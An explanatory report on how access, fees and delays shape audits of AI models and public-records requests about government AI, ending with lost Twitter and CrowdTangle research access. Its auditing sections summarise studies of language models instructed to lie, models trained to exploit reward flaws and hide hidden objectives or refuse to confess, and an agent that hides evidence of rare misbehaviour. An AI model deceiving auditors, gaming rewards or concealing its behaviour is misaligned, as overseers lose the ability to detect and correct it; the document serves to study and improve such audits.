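**Fairness gaps.** The auditor had to estimate the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, such as a lender's approval rates for men and women. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries at a time. With reasonably large probes, more queries cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. More access cut it by only 1 to 3 points. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, and an outsider can already see the outputs.

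In this task the developer sometimes cheated by answering a query with the model's response to a different input. That response gave the opposite prediction with about the same confidence. Similarly, a lender under audit might report an approval for someone its model had rejected.

Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest answer. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Probes that saw only the prediction scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or number of queries. Averaged over all query and computing budgets, access to the score behind the prediction raised AUROC by 0.08, access to the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06, and access to the first hidden layer by another 0.05. The average with full access was still only about 0.69.

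How much access an auditor needs here depends on how carefully the developer cheats. When Goyal and colleagues tried a cruder method of choosing the substitute, their simulated auditor could detect the cheating almost perfectly from the score alone. That auditor also had no other way to query the model. A real auditor could ask the same questions from an ordinary paid account and compare the answers, provided the model was already on sale and was meant to answer both accounts the same way.

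**Lies.** The third task used four open-weight language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models answered true-or-false questions, sometimes under instructions to deceive. For example, when told to lie about whether Bishkek is a city, Llama replied that it was a kind of Kyrgyz cuisine. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instruction. The table gives the AUROC for the largest probe, averaged across the four models.

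| What the auditor sees | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Text, probabilities and one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Text, probabilities and six hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

An auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the model's hidden layers scored 0.90, slightly worse than the 0.92 scored by one with 100 transcripts and access to a single hidden layer. Access to one layer gave nearly all the benefit of access to six. A company worried about its secrets could therefore give an auditor most of what this task requires without exposing the whole model. More computing power helped little, since making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts.

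Results varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. On Mistral, 1,000 transcripts with word probabilities were slightly better than 100 with one hidden layer, a ratio of about ten to one. On Gemma, it took 3,000 transcripts to match the 100 with a hidden layer, or about thirty to one. On Llama, 3,000 weren't enough, and on Qwen they fell well short, scoring 0.88 against 0.98. A regulator who used Mistral to decide how much access auditors need would set the requirement too low for Qwen.

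The high scores also depended on training with the same kind of lie. With full access and 3,000 transcripts, the probes averaged 0.99 on the kinds of lie they had trained on but 0.67 on new kinds, such as a model pretending not to know the answer to a question about weapons. Extra transcripts made probes with hidden layers slightly worse on average at spotting new kinds of lie. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie. An auditor with deep access could easily mistake such a probe for a general lie detector.

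### How far the results carry over

The classifiers in the fairness and falsification tasks had only five inputs each, so they are far simpler than GPT-6.2 Astra. The language models are more realistic, but the lies came from a benchmark, and all four are open-weight. Goyal and colleagues needed every level of access to run the comparison, which they couldn't have had with a closed commercial model.

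The contour charts, including those behind the fairness results, show the best of 64 runs at each combination, chosen by its score on the test itself. This makes the results look better than a real auditor should expect, since an auditor gets only one attempt. The lie-detection figures given here avoid this problem because they are averages over all 64 runs. However, a better method than these probes might achieve more with the same resources. The finding that access matters more for some tasks than others is more reliable than any particular estimate of how many queries make up for less access.

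*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), a study of commercial APIs, found a far more extreme exchange rate than any of these. The researchers wanted a cheap way to detect when a company silently changes a model. Their test sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply and records the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary a little between requests, so the test averages them over several requests and compares the averages from different times.

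Hourly checks that read a model's output probabilities would cost $0.14 for a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Two methods that read only the text would cost $146 and $332, so a company can make the check more than 1,000 times as expensive by leaving the probabilities out of its replies. The text-only methods were also less accurate, with AUROCs of 0.67 and 0.88 against 0.92. Chauvin and colleagues measured that accuracy on small open-weight models that they had altered themselves, so the figures may differ for a leading model. Only 23% of the model endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many companies' APIs, returned the probabilities.

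### Looking for a hidden objective

An auditor who doesn't know what to look for has a harder job than one measuring a known gap. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues tested this with an auditing game. They trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training scored answers and to hide that it was doing so. Teams who didn't know this then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the model's weights (the numbers that define it) and its training data succeeded, while the team limited to the API did not.

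This result is suggestive, but it comes from one model and one losing team, which may have been less skilled or less lucky. The game also doesn't show which kind of access mattered, because training data can reveal an objective to someone who never looks inside the model.

For *AuditBench*, a larger comparison, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They trained the models not to confess, then had an AI agent investigate each one repeatedly with different tools. The agent could make ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, a black-box one, raised that to 58%. None of the tools for reading or altering the model's internals did as well, and one meant to make the model more honest cut the success rate to 22%.

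The winning tools used another model to write many varied prompts, so much of their success came from extra queries. One hidden behaviour was to give Anthropic researchers nothing but praise. No white-box tool helped the agent find it. With a black-box tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the agent found it in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model, because the model kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic.

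That supports black-box auditing, but not with the access most outsiders have. The best tools either removed the usual chat format or wrote part of the model's reply for it, and an ordinary chatbot user can do neither. Results also depended on how a model had acquired its hidden behaviour. Among models given the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing, the best tool succeeded 83% of the time on those that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. On those that had learned it from example conversations, no tool improved on plain chat by more than about 2 percentage points. The investigating agent was also a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and often misused the tools. In one case the model's internals pointed to competitive programming, which was closely related to the hidden behaviour, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles.

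### The case against relying on black-box access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), the best-known argument that querying a model isn't enough, predates these experiments. It starts from the fact that a model has far too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all. Without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can rule out a failure, though queries can prove that one exists. Kaur's statistics have the same limit, because a clean AdvBench result shows only how the model responds to requests like those in AdvBench, and real users may ask for something else.

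White-box access helps partly because an auditor with the weights can calculate how small changes to a prompt would affect the answer, and use those calculations to search for failures instead of guessing. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, which can bring out abilities that the company trained it to hide, and can examine parts of the system separately. From outside, it may be impossible to tell whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it, which matters if a future customer will use the model without the filter.

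Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to the training data, documentation, code and results of the company's own tests. Auditors can use these to decide what to test. For example, if the people who rated a model's answers during training all came from one country, an auditor would know to test how the model treats users from other countries.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, put more emphasis on what auditors can learn from queries. They called black-box access the minimum needed for an informative audit, because it provides evidence about how the actual system behaves and creates less risk for the company than deeper access does. The two positions are compatible because the minimum may not be enough, and Cen and Alur left open when an auditor needs more.

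The later experiments support a narrower claim than the title of Casper and colleagues' paper. Black-box access is sufficient for some audits, and white-box tools can mislead the people who use them. Outsiders can also sometimes get the benefits of internal access without having it. In one of the paper's own examples, some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who developed them on open models and then tried them on the closed ones.

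### Which audits friction harms most

Having fewer queries or less access least weakens audits of frequent, visible behaviour. An outsider can measure a large fairness gap or a common medical error with a few hundred or a few thousand short questions, without access to the model's internals. Higher fees make the estimate less precise but rarely prevent it.

Fees and rate limits do much more harm to searches for rare failures, especially in agents. To have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-1,000 failure, a researcher would need 2,995 runs, which would cost between about $9,600 and $74,000 for the agent priced earlier, depending on caching. A researcher who could afford only a tenth of those runs would have a 26% chance of seeing the failure. The other 74% of the time, the test would miss it, and anyone who didn't check the sample size could be wrongly reassured.

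Limits on access do the most harm when the developer or the model may be hiding something. Spending more does little to make up for limited access in those cases, since the probes that saw only predictions did no better than chance at any budget. The hardest case is an agent that rarely misbehaves and hides the evidence when it does, because the auditor needs both many runs and records that the agent can't falsify. A researcher with an ordinary API account could not have bought the data that exposed the faked transcripts in the Hugging Face attack.

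## What do fees and delays do to requests for records on government AI?

Nobody sells API access to the software that a police department or welfare office uses, so outsiders who want to examine it usually have to request the agency's records. These can be free or cost tens of thousands of dollars, and they can arrive within days or only after the trial or vote they were needed for. Fees and delays often lead people to ask for less, and they tend to drop the records that would show how the system behaves in use.

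### How a request becomes a bill

A public records request starts with a letter or web form describing the documents. Agency staff search for them, check them for anything the law lets the agency withhold, black out those parts (redaction) and make copies. Some laws let the agency charge for every hour of this work, and some agencies require a deposit before they begin. A requester who gets a refusal, heavy redactions or no answer can often appeal within the agency and can then sue. Filing a federal lawsuit costs $405 plus any lawyer's fees, though a court can order the government to pay a successful requester's legal costs.

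When the record is a computer log, reading and redacting it can cost far more than finding it. Staff can find a log of 100,000 entries as quickly as a log of 100, but if the entries might name people, someone may have to check every one.

The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) bases federal fees on who is asking. States have their own laws, and *Fees for records*, a guide from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (RCFP), describes how widely those laws differ.

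| Rules | What the requester may have to pay for |
|---|---|
| US federal, commercial requesters | Search, review and copying |
| US federal, journalists and academic researchers | Copying after the first 100 pages |
| US federal, everyone else | Search after the first two hours, and copying after the first 100 pages |
| Virginia | The "actual cost" of finding, reviewing and supplying records, with no hourly cap |
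| Alaska | Search and copying, but not review for material the agency may withhold |
| California | Copying, plus some programming and data extraction for electronic records |
| Arkansas and Ohio | Copying, without staff time |
| UK | Usually only copying and postage, but the agency may refuse a request that exceeds a cost limit |

US federal agencies must waive or reduce their fees if releasing the records is likely to contribute significantly to public understanding of the government and isn't mainly in the requester's commercial interest. Agencies have 20 working days to respond to most requests, and one that misses its deadline generally can't charge for searching.

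British agencies can refuse a request that would cost too much to answer. The limit is £600 for central government and £450 for most other public bodies, which amounts to 24 and 18 hours of staff time at £25 an hour. Agencies can count the time they spend finding and extracting information, but not the time they spend redacting it. If redaction alone would be grossly burdensome, they can try to refuse under a separate rule on vexatious requests. A British requester can therefore get 17 hours of searching free, which might cost hundreds of dollars in Virginia. But a rich newsroom in Virginia can pay for 100 hours, while a British agency can refuse to do that much work even if the requester offers to pay.

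### The same request to nearly two dozen agencies

In June 2025 the Virginia Center for Investigative Journalism (VCIJ), a newsroom at the public broadcaster WHRO, sent nearly two dozen law enforcement agencies identical requests for records on automatic licence plate readers. These cameras use computer vision to turn pictures of passing cars into searchable records of where each car was seen. VCIJ asked for records including the audit logs for cameras supplied by Flock Safety, to find out which agencies had searched the data and why. It didn't ask for plate numbers or drivers' details.

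WHRO's *In Virginia, public information has a price* (April 2026) reports fee quotes ranging from nothing to more than $73,000. The James City County Sheriff's Office gave the highest quote, estimating more than 3,300 hours of work at $22 an hour, mostly to review the records and redact personal information. One person working full time would need over a year and a half to do that. Staunton's police quoted roughly $10,000. Culpeper's police quoted $6,969 for 120 hours at $58.08 an hour, and VCIJ withdrew that request. The police in two small towns, Bridgewater and Woodstock, supplied the data for free.

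James City County charged a lower hourly rate than Culpeper, the only other agency whose figures are public. Its quote was higher only because it expected the work to take more than 27 times as long. At Culpeper's rate, James City County's estimated 3,300 hours would have cost about $192,000.

Some of that difference may reflect the work involved. The requests were identical, but an agency whose officers search the cameras constantly will have more log entries to review. The method of redaction also affects how long the work takes. A records officer in Spokane County, Washington, told InvestigateWest for *Broken Records* that deleting a whole column of employees' birthdays would be easy. But the law there requires staff to hide the month and year and leave the day, so they have to draw a tiny box on every row. Two honest agencies could estimate very different hours for similar logs if one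 removed a column and the other checked each cell.

The spread in fees shows that a requester can't predict the price and has little way to check it, because only the agency has seen the records. It doesn't show that James City County was trying to hide anything. The spread also affects what the public learns, because a newsroom that could afford only the free logs would describe surveillance in Bridgewater and Woodstock, which may be very different from surveillance in a large county.

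Josh Stanfield, an anti-corruption activist, received an even larger quote when he asked the Virginia State Police for communications relating to Dataminr, whose AI software scans social media and other public sources for events its clients want to know about. The state police found more than 900,000 emails that might be relevant and estimated that the request would cost $1 million, or about $1.10 per email. Stanfield settled for the invoices and purchase orders, which cost him $24.80.

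He could learn from the invoices what the police had bought, but he had wanted to understand whom they were paying Dataminr to watch. A request for only some of the emails might still have been useful. Many of them could have been automated alerts, for example, and leaving those out might have cut the price sharply. But a requester has to know what is in the archive to suggest that. Clayton Tye, a privacy advocate in Newport News, deals with this by asking the records officer which part of his request takes the most time, and then what the request would cost without it.

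### Records that agencies can't find or never had

Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman ran the best-known early test of records laws as a way to examine government algorithms. For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), they filed 42 requests in 23 states about six prediction programs, including ones that gave risk scores to defendants awaiting trial and to families in the child welfare system. In almost every case, they didn't get enough information to evaluate the policy choices built into the program or judge whether it was fair. The biggest problem was that agencies often lacked the relevant documents, because they hadn't written them or hadn't obtained them from the company. Companies' claims of trade secrecy were a smaller problem.

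Requesters who persist sometimes get the records, though few newsrooms can spend two years trying. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom in the Netherlands, spent about that long requesting records on European systems that score welfare recipients for fraud risk. It eventually obtained Rotterdam's model and training data, and in 2023 it published an analysis with WIRED of how the city's scores treated different groups.

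Requests about newer systems can also fail because the software has no way to list the records. Draft One, sold by the police equipment company Axon, uses a version of ChatGPT to turn audio from an officer's body camera into a draft report. In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, asked dozens of agencies for reports written this way, along with logs, settings and contracts. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, replied that they couldn't list the reports and closed the request.

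The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida could identify reports written with Draft One because it makes officers add a sentence acknowledging that they used it. Staff searched for the product's name and found more than 3,000 reports from about four months. After seeing the estimated cost, EFF cut its request to ten reports.

Ten reports can show what the product's writing looks like, but they are too few to show how often the product makes mistakes. If one report in 20 contained a serious error, a random sample of ten would have only a 40% chance of including such a report.

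Lafayette's answer was also less final than it sounded. The police in Frederick, Colorado, asked Axon for help with a similar request from a reporter. An Axon representative first told them to go through each officer's log, and said this "wasn't a scenario we anticipated needing to make easy". But Axon was tracking the reports internally, and it soon exported a list. It later provided computer code so the department could make such lists itself.

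Requesters can't get the AI's first draft at any price, because Axon's Draft One doesn't keep it. An Axon product manager explained at a public discussion that the company didn't want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers. Another Axon employee argued that an officer using a word processor wouldn't have to save every draft either. The comparison holds for an officer's own revisions, but Draft One writes the first version itself, and an auditor needs that version to see which errors came from the AI and which the officer caught. Running the audio through Draft One again might produce a different text, especially if Axon had changed the model.

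### Waiting instead of paying

Washington state keeps its fees low, and requesters there are more likely to face a wait. Journalists at Cascade PBS and KNKX asked nearly a dozen Washington cities for two years of officials' ChatGPT conversations. OPB's *As Washington state government officials embrace AI, policies are still catching up* (2025) reported that they received thousands of pages. RANGE Media's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* reported that most were mundane, but that they also showed ChatGPT had partly written a letter from Bellingham's mayor supporting a grant for the Lummi Nation.

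The coverage focused on Bellingham and Everett because those cities had answered fastest and most fully. Seattle was still sending its logs in instalments when the stories came out. Nobody had reason to think that Bellingham used ChatGPT any worse than Seattle did, but Bellingham got most of the attention. Other cities could easily take this as a reason to respond slowly.

Some agencies may be unable to answer such requests at all. CSDA (2026), an association of special districts in California, told its members that these requests raise questions about whether districts must keep employees' prompts and whether they could find them.

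To compare speed and price, InvestigateWest sent the same two requests to 15 cities in Washington, Oregon and Idaho in December 2023. It asked for a list of earlier records requests and a week of messages involving senior officials. Vancouver, Washington, completed both within eight days, including more than 1,800 pages of messages, and charged nothing. Spokane took 129 days to send the list alone. Portland, Oregon, asked for $1,800 for the messages. Records staff in Portland and Spokane objected that the cities differed too much for a fair comparison. Still, Vancouver's response suggests that a city can provide records quickly without charging for them.

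A delay can make records worthless by the time they arrive, even if waiting for them is little burden to the requester. In April 2023, Emily Moyer asked Spokane for the disciplinary files of police officers involved in her fiancé's case. The first files came on 29 September and showed that one of the officers had repeatedly failed to turn on his body camera. By then, the officer had testified and her fiancé had begun a 16-year sentence. In the rule set out at the start, such a delay lowers V, the value of a finding, without raising the fees. A defendant who wanted the error records of a facial recognition system would have the same problem.

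Federal agencies are also falling behind on records requests. They received a record 1.7 million in the 2025 fiscal year and ended it with their largest backlog ever, Adam Marshall writes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*. The Department of Education took an average of 171 days to complete even a simple request.

### The suit over the White House testing framework

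In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which AI developers could give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access to their most capable models. The government and developers would also choose "trusted partners" to receive the models early. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. The White House announced at the start of August that the framework was complete, but didn't publish it. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) quotes an unnamed official as saying that "just because things are unclassified" didn't mean the government would broadcast them.

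Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, sent requests to four federal offices on 7 August. It asked them for the framework's text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a related clearinghouse through which companies and the government share information about software flaws.

*Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (2026), a sworn statement by the group's lawyer, records the responses. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The Office of Science and Technology Policy wouldn't accept a request sent as an attachment and asked her to paste the text into an email. By 1 September, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security hadn't acknowledged the requests, and none of the four agencies had ruled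 on the group's request for a fee waiver.

The group sued that day. It wanted the records quickly because a law that protects companies when they share cybersecurity information was due to expire on 30 September. A White House official had said GOLD EAGLE would be "fundamentally challenged" without the law. El-Mallawany told the court that records produced at the usual pace would arrive after Congress had finished debating its renewal.

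The lawsuit prompted the Office of Science and Technology Policy to release 132 pages by mid-September, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found them almost entirely redacted. They revealed little more than the names of two senior officials who had taken part in the discussions. On 15 September the two sides filed a report with the court that narrowed the request to four kinds of record: the framework, the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, the documents identifying trusted partners and the legal authority for both programmes.

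The government answered on 30 October, 84 days after the original requests. It had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld all of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

| What the government withheld | Pages | Its stated grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security, a 2015 cybersecurity law, and protection for internal advice |
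| A draft executive order discussing legal authority | 7 | Protection for internal advice |
| 28 emails and letters identifying trusted partners | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |

The government's list didn't include any terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite the September agreement. Agencies that agree to a narrower search can still claim that the law exempts the records they find.

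The national security claim is hard to reconcile with the official's remark that the framework was unclassified. The official may have spoken imprecisely, or the government may have classified the document later, which its rules allow under extra conditions. A judge can inspect the pages in private to decide whether the claim holds. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the claims by early November.

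In August, Protect Democracy mostly faced friction, since its lawyer could paste text into an email and wait. The October letter was a refusal, because the group can't get those pages by paying or waiting unless a court or the government changes the decision. Many other requests can be sorted by whether paying or waiting would produce the records. James City County offered its logs for $73,000, but California exempts police report narratives from disclosure, so requesters can't get them by paying a fee.

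Some cases are harder to classify. Lafayette's police refused to list their Draft One reports, but they might have been able to if they had asked Axon. A very high fee can also amount to a refusal. According to RCFP, Indiana courts could treat an excessive charge as a denial of access, though they haven't considered the point in any published decision. Silence is the hardest to classify, because the requester can't tell whether the records are coming.

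Other groups have sued to end that uncertainty. The Democracy Forward Foundation sued four federal agencies in October 2025, alleging that they hadn't answered its summer requests about the use of AI to write regulations, according to Mintz's *AI Accountability and Governance in Focus* (2025). Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership’s Records* (2026) describes a suit on behalf of The War Horse, a non-profit newsroom that wants to know how senior military officials use generative AI. Requesters without a legal organisation to act for them may have to keep waiting.

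### Capping fees and waiving them

Virginia's legislature came close to limiting fees for records requests in 2026. Senator Danica Roem's bill, SB 56, would have capped the hourly charge at the agency's median pay or the actual pay of the person doing the work, whichever was lower. If nobody at an agency could do the work at that rate, the agency could have asked a court for relief, according to VPAP's *SB56* (2026).

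The bill passed the Senate 40–0 on 6 February (Bill Sponsor, 2026). On 24 February a House subcommittee voted 10–0 to set it aside, which ended its chances for the year. A version with bipartisan support failed in 2025, when the House sent it back to a committee after committees had stopped meeting, according to WTOP's *Push to rein in Virginia FOIA costs heads back to General Assembly*.

Sands Anderson, a law firm that advises many local governments, had urged public bodies to oppose the 2026 bill. It warned that a cap could cause problems when a complex request needed specialised technical staff. This concern is reasonable for AI records, since the person who can export a model's logs may earn far more than the median clerk. The provision for court relief would have partly addressed it, though going to court over one request is expensive. The state's budget department noted that agencies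 charging more than the cap might lose revenue.

The bill would have lowered some of VCIJ's quotes but not the largest. If Culpeper's median pay were $35 an hour, its quote would have fallen from $6,969 to $4,200. James City County's rate of $22 was already below the starting pay of a deputy sheriff there, about $27 an hour, so a cap on hourly rates would not have reduced its $73,000 quote. To reduce that quote, legislators would have to limit the hours an agency can charge for or bar charges for redaction. In October, a subcommittee of the Virginia FOIA Council, which advises the legislature on the law, had two new drafts on fees before it.

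Public-interest waivers can remove the whole fee, but in many places the agency decides whether to grant one. Only one of nine cities in Oregon and Idaho, not counting Portland, granted InvestigateWest a full waiver. Portland offered one free hour, worth about $63 of its $1,800 estimate. InvestigateWest didn't pay the fees, so it never got all the records. Waivers also don't help if the agency won't rule on the waiver request, as Protect Democracy found.

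Portland's records supervisor argues that fees encourage people to narrow broad requests, which lets staff answer everyone sooner. But fees seem to deter some of the heaviest users least. An employee of the data broker LexisNexis made more than 9,000 requests to Portland in 2023, and the company paid over $110,000. David Cuillier, who co-wrote a 2023 study of the subject, concludes that companies that profit from records pay readily, while journalists, scholars and ordinary citizens give up.

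Free allowances leave less to the agency's judgment. Wyoming lets state agencies charge only when a request costs them $180 or more to fulfil. MuckRock's *Part One* reported in 2019 that, in an early case under that rule, an agency billed a requester over $400 for emails, then recalculated after a challenge and found the request should have been free. The rule gave the requester specific grounds to challenge the bill, but it helped only because the requester did so.

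### Who pays for redaction

In 2020 California's Supreme Court decided who pays for redacting public records. The National Lawyers Guild had asked the city of Hayward for records of how its police handled demonstrations in 2014, including body-camera video. Hayward billed the Guild $2,938.58 for 40.2 hours of staff time, about $73 an hour. State law lets agencies charge for "data extraction", and the city argued that the term included cutting exempt material out of the video.

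The court disagreed and held that extraction means retrieving the data someone needs, not removing the parts they can't have. Burke, Williams & Sorensen's *National Lawyers Guild v. City of Hayward*, a summary by a law firm with a public law practice, explains that an agency could charge for pulling demographic data on its employees out of a personnel database, but not for searching an inbox or redacting a file.

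A rule like this would have removed most of James City County's $73,000 quote, because review and redaction made up most of the hours. It would have lowered the quote far more than Roem's cap. But the work would still have taken 3,300 hours, and taxpayers would have paid for it.

Agencies that can't charge requesters for redaction have other ways to avoid the cost. The court noted that California agencies can withhold a record when the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the interest in disclosure, and that an undue burden on the agency can count toward withholding. Agencies also don't have to release the public parts of a record if they can't reasonably separate them from the exempt parts. A ban on redaction fees can therefore leave requesters with a long wait or a refusal instead of a high fee. That may still be an improvement, since a requester can challenge a refusal in court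 without first paying $73,000.

### Making the records cheaper to produce

Agencies can avoid much of the conflict over fees by buying software that makes records easy to find. Palm Beach County made its records easy to find with one sentence at the end of each report. A city could require a company to supply an exportable list of every use of its AI, with names and case details in separate columns that staff can remove at once. The best time to ask for this is before signing the contract, when the company still wants the sale.

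Draft One may already have improved, since Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) has a section on usage reports as well as audit logs. California has passed the law EFF wanted, which requires police to disclose when AI helped write a report and to keep the first draft for as long as the final one. The law makes an audit possible in principle, but outsiders there still can't get the reports through a records request, because police narratives are exempt.

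AI might also speed up the processing of requests. Marshall rates the risk as low when an agency uses AI to acknowledge requests or remove duplicate documents, and much higher when AI makes the decisions at the core of the law. He wants agencies to test whether a tool shortens response times. If AI could reliably redact names from a camera log, it would address the most expensive step in James City County, though a single missed name could expose someone the police were investigating.

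### Publishing before anyone asks

Governments can make some requests unnecessary by publishing lists of the AI systems they use. These lists mainly reduce what Herd and Moynihan call learning costs. A reporter who knows a program's name, its supplier and the office that runs it can write a narrow request, which is usually cheaper and faster to answer.

The lists have been far from complete. Since December 2020, an executive order has required most US federal agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the inventories of 20 agencies and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15. The inventories have since grown, to more than 1,700 uses in the 2024 round. But the requirement doesn't cover the intelligence agencies, and the Defense Department doesn't have to list its individual uses, so The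 War Horse couldn't have relied on an inventory to learn how military leaders use AI.

The British government made its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard mandatory for central departments in February 2024. Each record must include details such as how a tool works and who is responsible for it. By January 2025 the public site had only 33 records, a number that Parliament's Public Accounts Committee criticised.

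The Netherlands opened a national algorithm register in December 2022. Two years later, its Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations what AI they were using or trying out. They reported 433 systems, only 5% of which were in the register. A low figure was to be expected, since many of the systems were experiments and registration wasn't compulsory. But it meant that an agency's absence from the register was weak evidence that it wasn't using AI.

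Even a complete register wouldn't replace most of the requests described above. A reporter could look up James City County's cameras in it to learn what they do and who supplies them, but would still need the audit logs to find out who had searched the data and why.

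## How much research is lost when access is priced or withdrawn?

Even a small charge for access that used to be free can drive away a large share of users. The number of studies using Twitter data fell by 13% in 2024, the first full year after the company ended free research access. In 2003 Ireland began charging €15 for records requests that weren't about the requester's own affairs, and the number of those requests fell by about two-thirds within months.

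We can't directly measure how much AI research is lost when access is priced or withdrawn, because nobody records the studies that researchers never began. For example, a student might read a model's terms of service, worry about a lawsuit and pick another topic. Counting published papers doesn't help much, because research on language models has grown so fast that the total could still be rising even if barriers to access had stopped a third of it. Companies have also generally charged for API access to their leading models from the start, so there is no free period to compare with the present. The best evidence comes from other kinds of access that went from free to paid, or the reverse.

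### The price of Twitter data

Thousands of papers relied on Twitter's API, which let researchers collect public tweets in bulk. In February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought Twitter (now X), the company announced that it would end free access. Academics had been able to collect 100 million tweets a month for free, according to Nieman Lab's *Among all of his mistakes, don’t forget Elon Musk is singlehandedly crushing* (2023). The new $100 plan allowed 10,000 a month, and plans for large customers cost $42,000 to $210,000 a month.

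*The Rise and Fall of Twitter Data in Urban Analytics* (Smith, Gould and Manley, 2025) notes that Twitter's middle data plan cost $5,000 a month for 1 million tweets. The paper cites an earlier study of cities that used 11 million tweets. Collecting that many on the middle plan would take 11 months and cost $55,000.

Murtfeldt, Alterman and colleagues (2024) searched eight databases for studies that used Twitter data and found 13% fewer from 2023 than from 2022. But they searched in December 2023, probably before the databases had listed all of that year's papers. The October 2025 version of their paper, *RIP Twitter API*, counts 33,306 studies from 2006 to 2024. In this version, the annual number rose 0.6% in 2023 and fell 13% in 2024. The 2024 fall may also shrink as databases list more papers from that year.

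The number of Twitter studies grew by a median of 25% a year until 2022. In 2024 it fell 13% from its 2023 level, leaving it about 30% lower than if it had grown by 25% that year (0.87 ÷ 1.25 ≈ 0.70). Projecting the same growth from 2022, the last year before the change, gives a shortfall of 44%.

### Did the price cause the fall?

The 30% estimate assumes that growth would have continued at 25%, which is doubtful. Papers often take a year or more to appear, so most of those published in 2023 probably used tweets from before the paywall. The paywall therefore can't explain much of that year's standstill, and growth had probably slowed already. The shortfall in 2024 was 21% if output would otherwise have grown by 10%, and 13%, the drop Murtfeldt and colleagues observed, if it would have stayed level.

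Smith and colleagues found similar signs in research on cities. Papers using Twitter data dropped noticeably from 2022, and papers using any social media data began to decline in 2021. They suggest that fading interest in the platform may have contributed. People leaving X explains less of the fall in 2024, because the 8.4% drop in active US users that Smith and colleagues cite came after October, too late to affect most of that year's papers. The search method may explain a little, because a search for the word "Twitter" would miss a paper that mentioned only X.

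Publishing delays also hide some of the loss. According to *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), a review of work on automated accounts, researchers can still study X, but only with older datasets. A 2024 paper about tweets from 2021 counts as a Twitter study, but it can't show how the site changed under Musk. Scrutiny of the current platform therefore probably fell more than the number of papers did.

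### What happened to the projects

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which campaigned against the new prices, surveyed affected researchers later in 2023 and received 167 responses. Researchers had cancelled, halted or moved more than 100 projects, according to Josephine Lukito, who worked on the survey and discussed it in Columbia Journalism Review's *What happened to academic research on Twitter?* (2023). *The Closure of the Twitter Academic API* (Bruns, 2024) summarises a later talk in which her colleague Megan Brown put the share of affected projects at about 60%.

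The 60% figure includes projects that moved to other platforms, most often Reddit, followed by TikTok and YouTube, so it isn't the share of research lost. The survey was also aimed at people the change had affected, and those with a ruined project had the most reason to answer. Neither account gives a response rate.

Price was only one of the causes. Lukito said about half the respondents also worried about being sued. According to Bruns's notes, over half of researchers cancelled projects because of that worry. Lukito's account is probably safer to rely on, since she worked on the survey and people can fear a lawsuit without cancelling anything.

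Some projects survived in a weaker form, a loss that doesn't show up in a count of published papers. For *Wellness Influencer Responses to COVID-19 Vaccines on Social Media*, researchers had planned to find influencers by mapping who followed whom. After free access ended, they had only a random 10% sample of tweets, with no separate data on accounts, so they reconstructed the network from retweets. They had also planned to use Botometer, a tool for detecting automated accounts, but it stopped working when it lost access to the API.

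### CrowdTangle and its replacement

In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a free tool that anyone could use to see which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Only academics and non-profit researchers could apply for its replacement, the Meta Content Library, so access was limited mainly by eligibility rather than price. These rules made the library "virtually useless to journalists", according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meta has pulled the plug on CrowdTangle* (2024).

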